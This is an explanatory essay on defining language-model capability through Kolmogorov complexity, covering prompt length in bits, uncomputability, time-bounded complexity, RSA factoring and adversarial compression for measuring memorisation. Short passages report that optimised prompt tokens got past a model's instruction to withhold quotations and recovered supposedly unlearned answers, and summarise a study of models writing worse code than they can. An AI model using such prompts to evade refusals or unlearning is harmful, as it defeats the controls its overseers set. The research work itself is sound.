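# Kolmogorov-complexity definitions of language-model capability and where they break down

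## The definition and the ideas behind it

A language model is a program that continues text. Kolmogorov-complexity definitions of capability are attempts to specify what it means to say that a model "can" translate, write code or prove theorems. They use the number of bits that someone has to supply before the model produces a correct answer. A model has the skill if a few bits are enough to get a long answer, since most of the answer then comes from the model. It contributes almost nothing if the instructions have to be about as long as the answer.

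If a prompt contains the proof of a hard theorem and asks a model to repeat it, the model can produce a correct proof without being able to prove theorems. A definition of skill therefore needs to require more than that some prompt elicits a right answer. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) addressed the same problem for memorisation in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. One earlier definition counted a training text as memorised if an adversary could find any prompt that elicits it. They objected that the prompt might contain the whole text, in which case a model that is good at repeating would count as having memorised everything. They instead compared the length of the prompt with the length of the text, and the definition of skill below takes the same approach.

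### Tokens, prompts and greedy decoding

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The *prompt* is the text a user supplies. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the other tokens.

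To turn those probabilities into text, a decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. Chat products often pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, which makes the output deterministic, as *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) notes. We can therefore treat a prompt as a computer program and the model as the machine that runs it.

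### Kolmogorov complexity

The length of a program is what Kolmogorov complexity measures. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Fix a computer $U$, the *reference machine*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts:

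$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(r) : U(r) = x\}$$

Here $r$ ranges over programs and $\ell(r)$ is the length of $r$ in bits.

A string of one million zeros takes a million bits to write out, but a short loop can print it given only the number one million as input. Grünwald and Vitányi put the length of the shortest program that prints $n$ zeros at no more than $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant for the loop. The second term covers a format that marks where the number ends. For a million zeros, the bound is about 29 bits plus the constant. The first million binary digits of pi look like noise, but a fixed program can calculate them, so they also have a program of that length, up to a constant.

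For a million coin flips, by contrast, there is almost never a program much shorter than one that contains the string and prints it. Such a program exists for every string, so no string needs a description much longer than itself. Shorter descriptions are rare because there are at most $2^m$ descriptions of $m$ bits or fewer, so at most a fraction $2^{m-n}$ of all strings of length $n$ can have one. For example, at most one string in 1,024 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

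Kolmogorov complexity is highest for pure noise, which is why the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), doubts that it is much use as a measure of complexity. It is right for present purposes, which are to measure how much someone has to be told in order to write a string down, because a person writing down noise has to be told the whole string.

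No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, so in practice a figure for $K$ is an upper bound given by the length of a known program that outputs the string. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

*Conditional* complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input, not counting $y$ itself. If $x$ is a copy of $y$, the program can simply print its input, so it is only a few bits long even when $y$ is a record of a million coin flips. Grünwald and Vitányi quote a less trivial example from Kolmogorov, the amount of information in the translation of a novel relative to the original. A program given the original still has to specify the translator's choices, but not the plot.

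The difference $K(x) - K(x \mid y)$ is the number of bits that $y$ saves in describing $x$. In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) starts from this difference, with a prompt as $y$, to ask how much a user contributed to a language model's output. A definition of skill concerns the model rather than the user.

### The two-part count

Let $q$ be a problem, $z$ a solution that a judge or a checking procedure accepts, $M$ the model and $p$ a prompt given to the model along with the problem. The cost of the solution with the model's help has two parts:

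$$C_M(z \mid q) = \min_p \,\bigl[\, \ell(p) + K(z \mid p, q, M) \,\bigr]$$

The first part is the length of the prompt in bits. The second is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when given the prompt, the problem and the model. This program can run the model on the prompt and then correct the output. The model has the skill for this problem when the sum is far below $K(z \mid q)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the same solution from the problem alone. Both sides take the problem statement as given, since the length of a long statement would otherwise obscure the difference between them.

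Two-part counts of this kind are common in statistics and machine learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) uses one for datasets, adding the length of a description of the process that generated the data to the length of a description of the data given that process. A simple process that leaves a lot unexplained can give the same total as an elaborate one that explains everything. In the definition of capability, the prompt takes the place of the process, and a user can similarly write a longer prompt and leave less to correct, or a shorter one and leave more.

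A model that repeats a proof from its prompt gets no credit under this definition. Anyone who holds the prompt can extract the proof with a very short program and no language model, so the prompt cannot be much shorter than the proof's shortest description. Using the model therefore lowers the sum by at most a constant. Pass describes the same situation from the user's side. If the prompt supplies a target string of random tokens, nearly the string's full description length counts as the prompt's value.

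Even with a useless model, the sum exceeds $K(z \mid q)$ by at most a constant, because the prompt can be empty and the second part of the count can ignore the model and describe $z$ directly. If the sum is smaller than $K(z \mid q)$, the difference is how much the model shortens the description.

A large saving on a long answer cannot be a fluke. With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output, so for a given problem all the prompts of up to 60 bits lead to at most $2^{60}$ different outputs. These prompts can reach at most about one in $10^{704}$ of the $2^{2400}$ strings of 2,400 bits, so if one of them produces a correct solution of that length, something in the model's weights is responsible.

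The choice of $z$ needs care because an answer can contain bits that are irrelevant to the task. Pass imagines that a model proves a conjecture of Paul Erdős unaided, and someone then appends a meaningless random string to the proof. A prompt that supplies the string would get credit for almost all of the string's bits, though it contributed nothing to the mathematics. The string would also ruin a measurement of skill, since a model that can prove the theorem from a one-line request would seem to need a long prompt. Ordinary answers contain milder padding, such as variable names, the order of the steps and the phrasing. It is sensible to let $z$ be any accepted solution and, on both sides of the comparison, use the one that needs the fewest bits. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) uses a version of this, the shortest prompt that leads to any output satisfying a given specification.

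### Two readings

On the strict reading, the prompt alone must produce $z$. The second part of the count is zero, and the cost is simply the length of the shortest prompt that works. Cosma's main definition is of this type. It takes a fixed model that has been through instruction training and asks for the shortest plausible prompt that makes deterministic decoding produce the target text. "Plausible" means readable by a human, which excludes strings of arbitrary tokens. The prompt is the program and the model is the interpreter. (An ordinary computer would need a few more bits of instruction, to run the model and print the result. The strict reading treats these as part of the machine.)

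The looser reading allows a few bits to remain, so it can count near misses. Under the strict reading, a model gets no credit for a long program that is correct except for one character.

But the second part, the correcting program, has to be short. If its length were unlimited, it could contain a prompt of its own and feed it to the model, so moving all the bits from the first part to the second would change the sum by no more than a constant. The separate prompt would be unnecessary, and the count would reduce to $K(z \mid q, M)$, the complexity of the solution given the problem and the model. That quantity is legitimate but broader. A program could make it low by extracting the solution from the model's weights in a way that no user could by typing into the model.

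As an illustration, suppose a problem asks for a piece of software and the solution is a 300-character program. At eight bits a character, the program takes 2,400 bits, and we assume it has no shorter description without the model. A 60-bit prompt gets the model to write the program with one character wrong. Correcting the error takes 8.2 bits to specify which of the 300 positions is wrong and 6.6 bits to specify which of 95 printable characters belongs there, or about 15 bits in all. The total is 75 bits, one thirty-second of the length without the model, so on the looser reading the model has the skill.

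The 60-bit prompt fails under the strict reading. If adding 30 bits, such as a warning about the first line of the loop, leads the model to the correct program, the required prompt length is 90 bits. The conclusion is the same under both readings here, but it could differ if no short warning would correct the error.

A weaker model, by comparison, needs a 1,900-bit prompt that spells out the algorithm almost line by line, and it still leaves 300 bits of mistakes. Its total is 2,200 bits, a saving of 8 per cent. A prompt that contains the program plus a 40-bit request to repeat it brings the total to 2,440 bits, slightly more than with no model. The definition sets no threshold between 75 and 2,200 bits, so whoever applies it has to choose one, and the choice is easy only when the totals are as far apart as these.

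### Counting the bits of a prompt

All of this requires a way to measure a prompt in bits. A crude way is to record the token at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, identifying one takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so a 20-token prompt takes about 332 bits, enough to single out one of the $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prompts of that length. A few more bits must mark where the prompt ends.

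That price is far too high for ordinary English, because almost all of those $10^{100}$ prompts are gibberish. A language model can serve as a compressor. If it gives the next token a probability of one half, a suitable code spends one bit on that token; at one in 1,024, it spends ten. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the total for a text $x$ of $T$ tokens in a context $c$:

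$$L(x \mid c) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. A standard technique, arithmetic coding, turns the text into a bit string of almost exactly this length, and anyone with the same model can turn it back. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, on a machine that has the model built in. If the tokens of a fluent 20-token request have a probability of one in eight each (again an illustrative figure), the request costs three bits a token, or 60 in all. That is the prompt of the worked example. Written raw, 60 bits would not stretch to four tokens.

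Counting tokens hides this difference. Twenty tokens of plain English take perhaps 60 bits to encode, while twenty tokens of optimised nonsense take 332. The nonsense could take even more under the formula, since a language model gives it very low probabilities, so it makes sense to allow both codes and use one extra bit to indicate which applies. A prompt's length in bits doesn't measure its usefulness, though. Pass points out that a short hint can be decisive while a long prompt is irrelevant or even harmful, which is why the definition uses the shortest prompt that works rather than whatever prompt somebody wrote.

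Measuring a prompt by its compressed length can credit a model with knowledge that belongs to the compressor. Suppose the compressor is a powerful language model that has memorized a famous proof, and the model being tested is a weak one that can only repeat its input. The prompt "repeat this", followed by the proof, compresses to very little because the compressor predicts the proof almost perfectly. The weak model then appears to turn a tiny prompt into a proof. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* treats the model, the tokenizer and the coding rules as part of a public protocol, so any length holds only relative to them. Applied to skill, this means using the same compressor to measure the proof's length without the weak model. That length is also short, so the weak model no longer appears skilled.

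### The informal ancestor

The idea behind the definition predates its mathematical form. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's language model trained on computer code. In an appendix on alignment, Chen and colleagues wanted to identify cases where the model writes worse code than it could, so they had to define what it could do. They call a model capable of a task X if it has "the (possibly latent) capacity to perform task X".

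That definition is nearly circular on its own, so they add "some sufficient conditions". One is that somebody can make the model perform X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used, by surgery on the model, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The other is that the model is capable of some task Y that it could not solve without doing X.

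Chen and colleagues treat eliciting a behaviour through prompting or a little fine-tuning as sufficient but not necessary for capability, so a model that meets neither condition may still be capable. They also require that the technique harness something already in the model. This requirement excludes the repeated proof, but they give no way to check it. They mention the amount of data for fine-tuning but set no limit on the size of prompts. The two-part count replaces this requirement with a number, and *Bits That Count* attempts something similar for fine-tuning by measuring how many bits of predictive information a model absorbs from the new data.

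Chen and colleagues applied the informal notion of capability in an experiment with 158 short programming problems, each with a description and tests. They wrote subtly buggy solutions for 30 of the problems. Before each test problem, they placed three solved examples from the 30, either all correct or all buggy, and never the problem under test. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues inferred from the results with correct examples that the model was capable of better code than it wrote after buggy ones.

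Most people would accept that inference, but the two-part count as stated so far would not support it when applied to a single problem. A prompt with three solved examples might take 3,000 bits even after compression, more than the 2,400 bits of the solution in the worked example.

The inference can be saved because a skill covers a class of problems, and one prompt can serve the whole class. Chen and colleagues drew fresh examples for each problem, but if a single set served all 158, its 3,000 bits would come to 19 per problem. The natural extension of the definition counts the shared prompt once, adds the bits still needed for each solution, and compares the total with the bits needed for all the solutions without the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* goes further and replaces the individual solutions with the shortest program that reaches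 a target score on the whole task.

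## Factoring a large number: uncomputability and running time

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has shown a practical way to recover the two primes from the product. RSA encryption depends on this difference. A language model that could factor such numbers would have a remarkable skill, but the two-part count cannot detect it if the reference machine is an ordinary universal computer with no limit on its running time.

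### A short program for every checkable answer

The following Python program takes a number N, tries every possible divisor from 2 upwards, and prints the first one that works along with the other factor:

```
d=2
while N%d:d+=1
print(d,N//d)
```

The factoring program is 32 characters long, or 256 bits at eight bits a character, and the same program works for a number with six digits or six million. If $q$ is a product of two primes and $z$ is the pair of primes, then $K(z \mid q)$ is at most 256 bits with Python as the reference machine, even without a language model.

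The same trick works far beyond factoring. Suppose a problem comes with a *verifier* $V$, a program that reads a candidate solution and always answers yes or no. A short loop can go through all strings in order of length, pass each one to $V$, and print the first that $V$ accepts. If $c$ is the length of the loop, some accepted solution satisfies

$$K(z \mid q) \le \ell(V) + c$$

Proof checkers are verifiers, so every theorem with a formal proof has a proof whose description is no longer than a proof checker plus a loop that searches for the proof. A set of software tests with a time limit is also a verifier. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a 2,400-bit program had no shorter description without the model. If a program only has to pass the tests to be accepted, "search until the tests pass" may well be a shorter description of an accepted program.

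The definition therefore fails in both of its possible forms. If a model has a skill whenever the total is small, then every model has every checkable skill, even an empty model that outputs nothing, because the program counted in the second part of the total can ignore the model and search for the answer. If the total has to be far below $K(z \mid q)$, then models have practically no checkable skills, because $K(z \mid q)$ is already so small that the total can hardly be lower. The strict reading, under which the prompt must make the model itself print the answer, avoids crediting the empty model. But the prompt's length still has to be compared with a baseline, and that baseline is still tiny.

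### Why nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity

Unlimited running time also makes $K$ impossible to compute. The obvious method for a string $x$ is to run every program up to about the length of $x$ and pick the shortest one that prints $x$. Some of those programs never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. That rules out the obvious method but leaves open whether a cleverer one exists.

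The proof that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string resembles a paradox that Bertrand Russell attributed to the librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has 57 letters, so it seems to define a number that has no definition under sixty letters.

Suppose a program one million bits long computes $K$ for every string. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, compute $K$ for each, and print the first string whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits. The second program consists of the first one, a loop of perhaps 1,000 bits, and the number two million, which takes about 30 bits to write, so it is about 1,001,030 bits long. But it prints a string that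 no program shorter than two million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a program for $K$ of any length, because we can raise the threshold to match, and writing a threshold of $n$ takes only a little more than $\log_2 n$ bits.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves the stronger result that no computable function defined on infinitely many strings gives the correct Kolmogorov complexity everywhere it is defined, even if it is undefined on all other strings. It is still possible to work out the complexity of particular strings.

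In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin applied the same argument to mathematical proof. Given axioms that imply only true statements, a program can list all the proofs from them until it reaches one that ends in "$K(x) > L$" for some string $x$, then print $x$. The program contains the axioms and the number $L$, but for large $L$ it is shorter than $L$ bits, so the proven statement would be false and no such proof can exist. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) concludes that a theory cannot prove that a string is more complex than the theory itself, up to a constant. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the limit $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Almost all long strings are more complex than that, but nobody can prove it for any particular string.

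### One-sided evidence

Upper bounds on $K$ are much easier to get, since any program that prints the string provides one. We can improve them mechanically by running all the candidate programs for $t$ steps, noting the length of the shortest that has printed $x$, and then increasing $t$. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the standard proof that this estimate never rises and eventually equals the true complexity. But Vitányi shows that no procedure can determine when the estimate has reached that value. For any $t$ and any margin we choose, the estimate is still too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

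Finding a short program that works therefore shows that a sequence's complexity is low, but failing to find one shows very little. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write the shortest program they could for a given sequence of numbers, and ran each program to check it. The researchers had generated some of the sequences from programs of their own, so they knew that compact programs existed for these. OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced 45 per cent of them, and its correct programs were on average 1.65 times as long as the output of gzip, a standard compression tool. A smaller model that the researchers trained on a million such programs reproduced 92.5 per cent, with programs 0.56 times as long as gzip's output. Part of that gain comes from an encoding suited to the trained model's special-purpose programming language. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's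 attempts would have judged the sequences far more complex than they were.

This causes problems for both sides of the comparison in claims about skill. A short prompt that works proves that the total with the model is low, but if nobody finds one, the model may still have the skill. Showing that the model has the skill also requires showing that $K(z \mid q)$ is high. That takes a lower bound, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proving one beyond a few thousand bits. The counting argument from the previous section doesn't provide this bound, because it applies to almost all strings, and a solution to a problem is not a string picked at random. In practice, anyone who reports a saving compares the model's prompt with the shortest description they have found without the model.

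### Charging for time

The trial-division program is short, but nobody could wait for it to finish. One repair is to admit only programs that finish in time. *Time-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution within $T$ steps:

$$K^T(z \mid q) = \min\{\ell(r) : U(r,q) = z \text{ within } T \text{ steps}\}$$

Another repair, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, lets a program run for any length of time but charges for it. *Levin complexity*, or $Kt$, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

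$$Kt(z \mid q) = \min_{r:\,U(r,q)=z} \bigl[\, \ell(r) + \log_2 T(r,q) \,\bigr]$$

Here $T(r,q)$ is the number of steps that program $r$ takes on problem $q$. Doubling the running time costs one bit. The logarithm makes sense if we imagine somebody looking for the answer by trying programs blindly. There are $2^\ell$ programs of length $\ell$, and running each of them for $T$ steps takes $2^{\ell} \times T = 2^{\ell + \log_2 T}$ steps in all. $Kt$ is therefore roughly the logarithm of the total work. (Pass adapts it to language models that reason before they answer.)

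Under $Kt$, "search until the verifier accepts" no longer gives a low-complexity description, because blind search never saves many bits over putting the answer in the program. A search that succeeds on candidate number $m$ has taken at least $m$ steps, which adds at least $\log_2 m$ bits. About $\log_2 m$ bits are also enough to write down $m$, and a program that contains $m$ can construct that candidate immediately.

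### A 2,048-bit number

RSA-2048 uses a number of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, that is the product of two primes of 1,024 bits each. Anyone who has one prime can get the other by division. There are three obvious ways to describe the factors given the number:

| Method | Program length in bits | Log of running time | $Kt$ for one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a stored factor | about 1,090 | about 10 | about 1,100 |
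| Trial division | 256 | about 1,024 | about 1,280 |
| Number field sieve | 20,000 (illustrative) | about 117 | about 20,120 |

Trial division needs up to $2^{1024}$ steps, so it comes out slightly worse than storing the factor. The number field sieve is the fastest method known for ordinary computers. Its estimated running time for a number $N$ is roughly

$$\exp\!\left[\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right]$$

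which is about $2^{117}$ steps for 2,048 bits. That is an enormous improvement on trial division, but the program for the sieve is long. For a single number the sieve only beats storing the factor if somebody can write it in about 120 characters.

Since a skill covers a class of problems, the program's length should count once for the whole class. Over 1,000 different numbers, a 20,000-bit program adds 20 bits per number, which brings the sieve's total to about 137 bits per number, compared with more than 1,024 for storing the factors. But the running time has to count separately for every number. If we treated all 1,000 answers as one long string and took the logarithm of the total time, trial division would describe the whole list in about 1,290 bits, and the brute-force objection would apply again.

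Even the corrected figure of 137 bits is misleading, because a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would take about five billion years to complete $2^{117}$ steps. $Kt$ is useful for ranking methods, but a small $Kt$ does not mean that anyone can carry out the calculation. A definition of skill therefore also needs a limit on running time.

Recent records suggest where to set it. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) describes the factoring of RSA-250, an 829-bit number, which took about 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu used the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), that AI agents helped optimise the code, and that the computation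 took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost about $414,000. Scientific American notes that anyone can confirm the result with one division. In the same month, an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help break an 896-bit challenge in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

These numbers are far shorter than 2,048 bits. The formula gives about $2^{80}$ steps for RSA-260, $2^{36}$ times fewer than for RSA-2048. Security ratings imply a similar gap. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, and the US standards institute NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at about 112. Scaling up Lu's calculation by $2^{36}$ gives roughly a trillion GPU-years for RSA-2048.

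In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. According to *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026), a Chinese-language review of the evidence, no government, company or research team had announced as of December 5 that anyone had broken it. The US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but did not name the algorithms. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that RSA was not affected.

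The time estimates also assume an ordinary computer. Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently, and 路老闆 cites Craig Gidney's 2025 estimate that one with fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could factor RSA-2048 in under a week. No such machine exists yet. Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant, but when there is a time limit, the kind of computer can matter a great deal.

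### How much of the answer a hint must supply

Suppose a user gives a model part of the answer and the model finds the rest. Don Coppersmith proved in 1996 that half the bits of one prime are enough to factor the number quickly when the two primes are about the same size. For RSA-2048, that is about 512 bits.

Suppose we know the first 512 bits of the prime, $p$. Then $p = p_0 + x$, where $p_0$ is known and $x$ is less than $2^{512}$. Both $N$ and $p_0 + x$ are divisible by $p$. Coppersmith's method multiplies together powers of these two expressions to get many polynomials in $x$ that are all divisible by some power $p^m$ at the correct value of $x$. A procedure called lattice reduction then combines them into a polynomial with coefficients so small that its value at the correct $x$ is smaller than $p^m$. That value is still divisible by $p^m$, so it must be zero, and we can find $x$ by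 solving an ordinary equation.

A user can supply fewer bits if the computer guesses the rest. Every missing bit doubles the number of guesses, so under $Kt$ each bit removed from the hint adds one bit of running time. Suppose we allow $2^{80}$ steps, about as many as the formula gives for RSA-260, and each attempt at lattice reduction takes $2^{30}$ steps. That allows $2^{50}$ attempts, so the hint can omit 50 bits, leaving about 462.

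This gives a fairer baseline for the model. With the same time limit, a known algorithm could recover a 1,024-bit factor from a 462-bit hint, not counting the fixed length of its code. A model that returns the factor from the same hint has therefore only matched the algorithm, even though the prompt is less than half as long as the factor. A model that could do it from a 60-bit prompt, for many different numbers, would outperform every published method for ordinary computers.

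### What the repairs cost

Both repaired quantities are computable. For $K^T$, we can run every program up to the length of the stored answer and stop each one after $T$ steps. For $Kt$, the program that stores the answer gives an upper limit on the sum of length and log running time, so we can ignore any program for which either term exceeds that limit. That leaves a finite number of programs to run for a finite time. For a 1,024-bit factor, though, there are more than $2^{1000}$ such programs, so the calculation is possible only in principle.

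There is good reason to think that no dramatically faster method exists. Pass cites work by Eric Allender and colleagues on how hard these quantities are to compute in the worst case, and joint work with Yanyi Liu that connects their difficulty on typical strings to *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one. If one-way functions exist, so do *pseudorandom generators*, programs that quickly expand a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The generator and seed together form a short, fast program for the long string, so the string has low time-bounded complexity. Real coin flips almost never do, so a fast algorithm for time-bounded complexity could tell the two apart and break the generator. Most modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to break such generators.

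The figures above are also only upper bounds. They come from the best known algorithms, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so they would fall if somebody found a better algorithm.

The repaired versions are also less elegant, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* acknowledges. Without a time limit, reversing a one-to-one function never takes a much longer program than computing it, since a program can try every input until one gives the right output. Finzi and colleagues point out that this symmetry disappears once computation is limited. For a definition of skill, this is an advantage, because otherwise multiplying and factoring would count as equally easy.

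### Information for an observer with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues argue that measures of information in general should account for limits on computation. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games from only the rules and self-play. The rules and training algorithm together form a short description of the trained network, so the network contains very little information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, even though it plays better than any human.

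The example is also a problem for the two-part count. A program without access to a model $M$ can use $K(M)$ bits to reconstruct it and then run it as before. The model can therefore save at most $K(M)$ bits plus a constant, however many problems it solves. For a network like AlphaZero, $K(M)$ is the length of the training code plus a few details such as the random seed. The network's skill counts for almost nothing when running time is unlimited, because the program can train the network again.

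As an alternative, Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data. The definition is another two-part count. Let $X$ be a random source of data, and consider all programs $P$ that can calculate the probability of any possible outcome, and draw samples, within a time limit $T$. Choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]$$

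The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to this observer. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the right probabilities, but their time-bounded entropy is as high as possible.

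Time-bounded entropy differs from $K^T$ and $Kt$ on the output of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. $K^T$ is low for any reasonable time limit, and so is $Kt$, because the seed and the generator together form a short, fast program. But an observer who sees only the output has no feasible way to find that program. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. $K^T$ and $Kt$ account for the time needed to run the program but not the time needed to find it. The same problem arises with prompts that are short but take a lot of computation to find.

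Epiplexity measures data rather than skill, and it applies to a distribution, so it does not assign a value to the factors of one particular number. It is also hard to determine. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they describe as a very modest amount of structure. To estimate epiplexity for real data, they consider only neural networks, since a search over all programs is intractable. One of their estimates adds up, over the course of training, how far a network's prediction error exceeds its final level. A shorter program of some other kind might describe the same data better, but the estimate would not reflect it.

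## Famous quotations: the shortest prompt that reproduces a text

In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a version of the strict reading, the length of the shortest prompt that works, though they were interested in copyright rather than skill. A court may want to know whether a model's weights contain a particular passage, and reproducing the passage from a prompt that already includes it is no evidence that they do.

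Their measure, the *adversarial compression ratio*, compares two lengths:

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the target text, and $|x^*|$ is the number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model $M$ produce exactly that text under greedy decoding. A ratio $|y|/|x^*|$ above 1 counts as memorisation. A prompt that asks the model to repeat the text scores below 1, because it contains the whole text plus the request.

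Nobody can try every prompt, so an optimiser searches for a short one. It starts from random tokens and adjusts them to make the target text more probable. If the prompt reproduces the text, the optimiser tries a shorter one; otherwise, it tries a longer one. For the reasons in the previous section, the search can only give an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one.

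### Tests on Pythia

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. These are the results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets):

| Texts | Mean ratio | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
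| Wikipedia sentences from the Pile | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random strings of 3 to 17 tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

The news sentences date from after the models' training, and there were 100 random strings. The Wikipedia sentences that passed, such as a stock description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis, appear many times on the internet.

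Larger models compressed more quotations. The share with a ratio above 1 was 15 per cent at 410 million parameters, 47 per cent at 1.4 billion, 55 per cent at 6.9 billion and 56 per cent at 12 billion. The mean ratio rose from 0.63 to 1.17, 1.36 and 1.56. The share hardly changed between the two largest models, so the rise in their mean ratio came mostly from shorter prompts rather than from compressing more quotations.

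The search can also find text that ordinary requests no longer produce. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat to abstain from giving famous quotations. It refused a plain request for one, but adding a few optimised tokens to the request still produced the quotation. They also trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about invented authors, and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, it could not complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, yet short prompts still elicited a considerable share of them. A test of latent capability needs this property, because a model may have a skill that ordinary requests don't reveal.

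### How much the controls prove

The result for random strings was almost guaranteed in advance. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, according to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), so there are about 50,000 strings of exactly $n$ tokens for every prompt shorter than $n$ tokens. Each prompt has only one output, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, whatever the model. The chance of finding at least one among 100 strings is at most 0.2 per cent.

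That argument doesn't cover the news sentences, because sensible English makes up a tiny fraction of all token strings and short prompts might produce much of it. Suppose a 20-token news sentence can be encoded in 80 bits using a model's probabilities. There are about $2^{94}$ prompts of six tokens. If their outputs were distributed roughly according to those probabilities, more than 10,000 of the prompts would produce the sentence, and its true ratio would be at least 3.3. This is only a rough argument, because greedy decoding doesn't distribute outputs that neatly. But no search can cover $2^{94}$ prompts, so the zero in the table may reflect the limits of the optimiser more than those of the model.

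The low averages are further evidence of this. If a model can repeat a text on request, the shortest prompt is at most a few tokens longer than the text, so the ratio shouldn't fall far below 1 unless the text is very short. Yet one 26-token passage needed a 45-token prompt. Either the model was bad at repeating text or the search missed a much shorter prompt. As a check, Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a cruder random search, which did slightly worse but showed the same pattern across the types of text. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one optimiser, though both methods could miss the same short prompts.

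There is also some evidence of false positives. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that they never observed compression of text from outside the training data, but 11 per cent of their paraphrased quotations had a ratio above 1. Some of these may be close to variants that appear in the Pile, but otherwise the model compressed sentences that were not in its training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. A 22-token prompt was enough to reproduce the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing all the shots you don't take is 17 tokens long and needed a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21.

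This counterexample has weaknesses of its own. The prompt contains several of the remark's main words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues also relaxed the rule for success, requiring a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token instead of requiring greedy decoding to produce the text. The probability of the whole 23-token remark could therefore be as low as $0.9^{23}$, or about 9 per cent.

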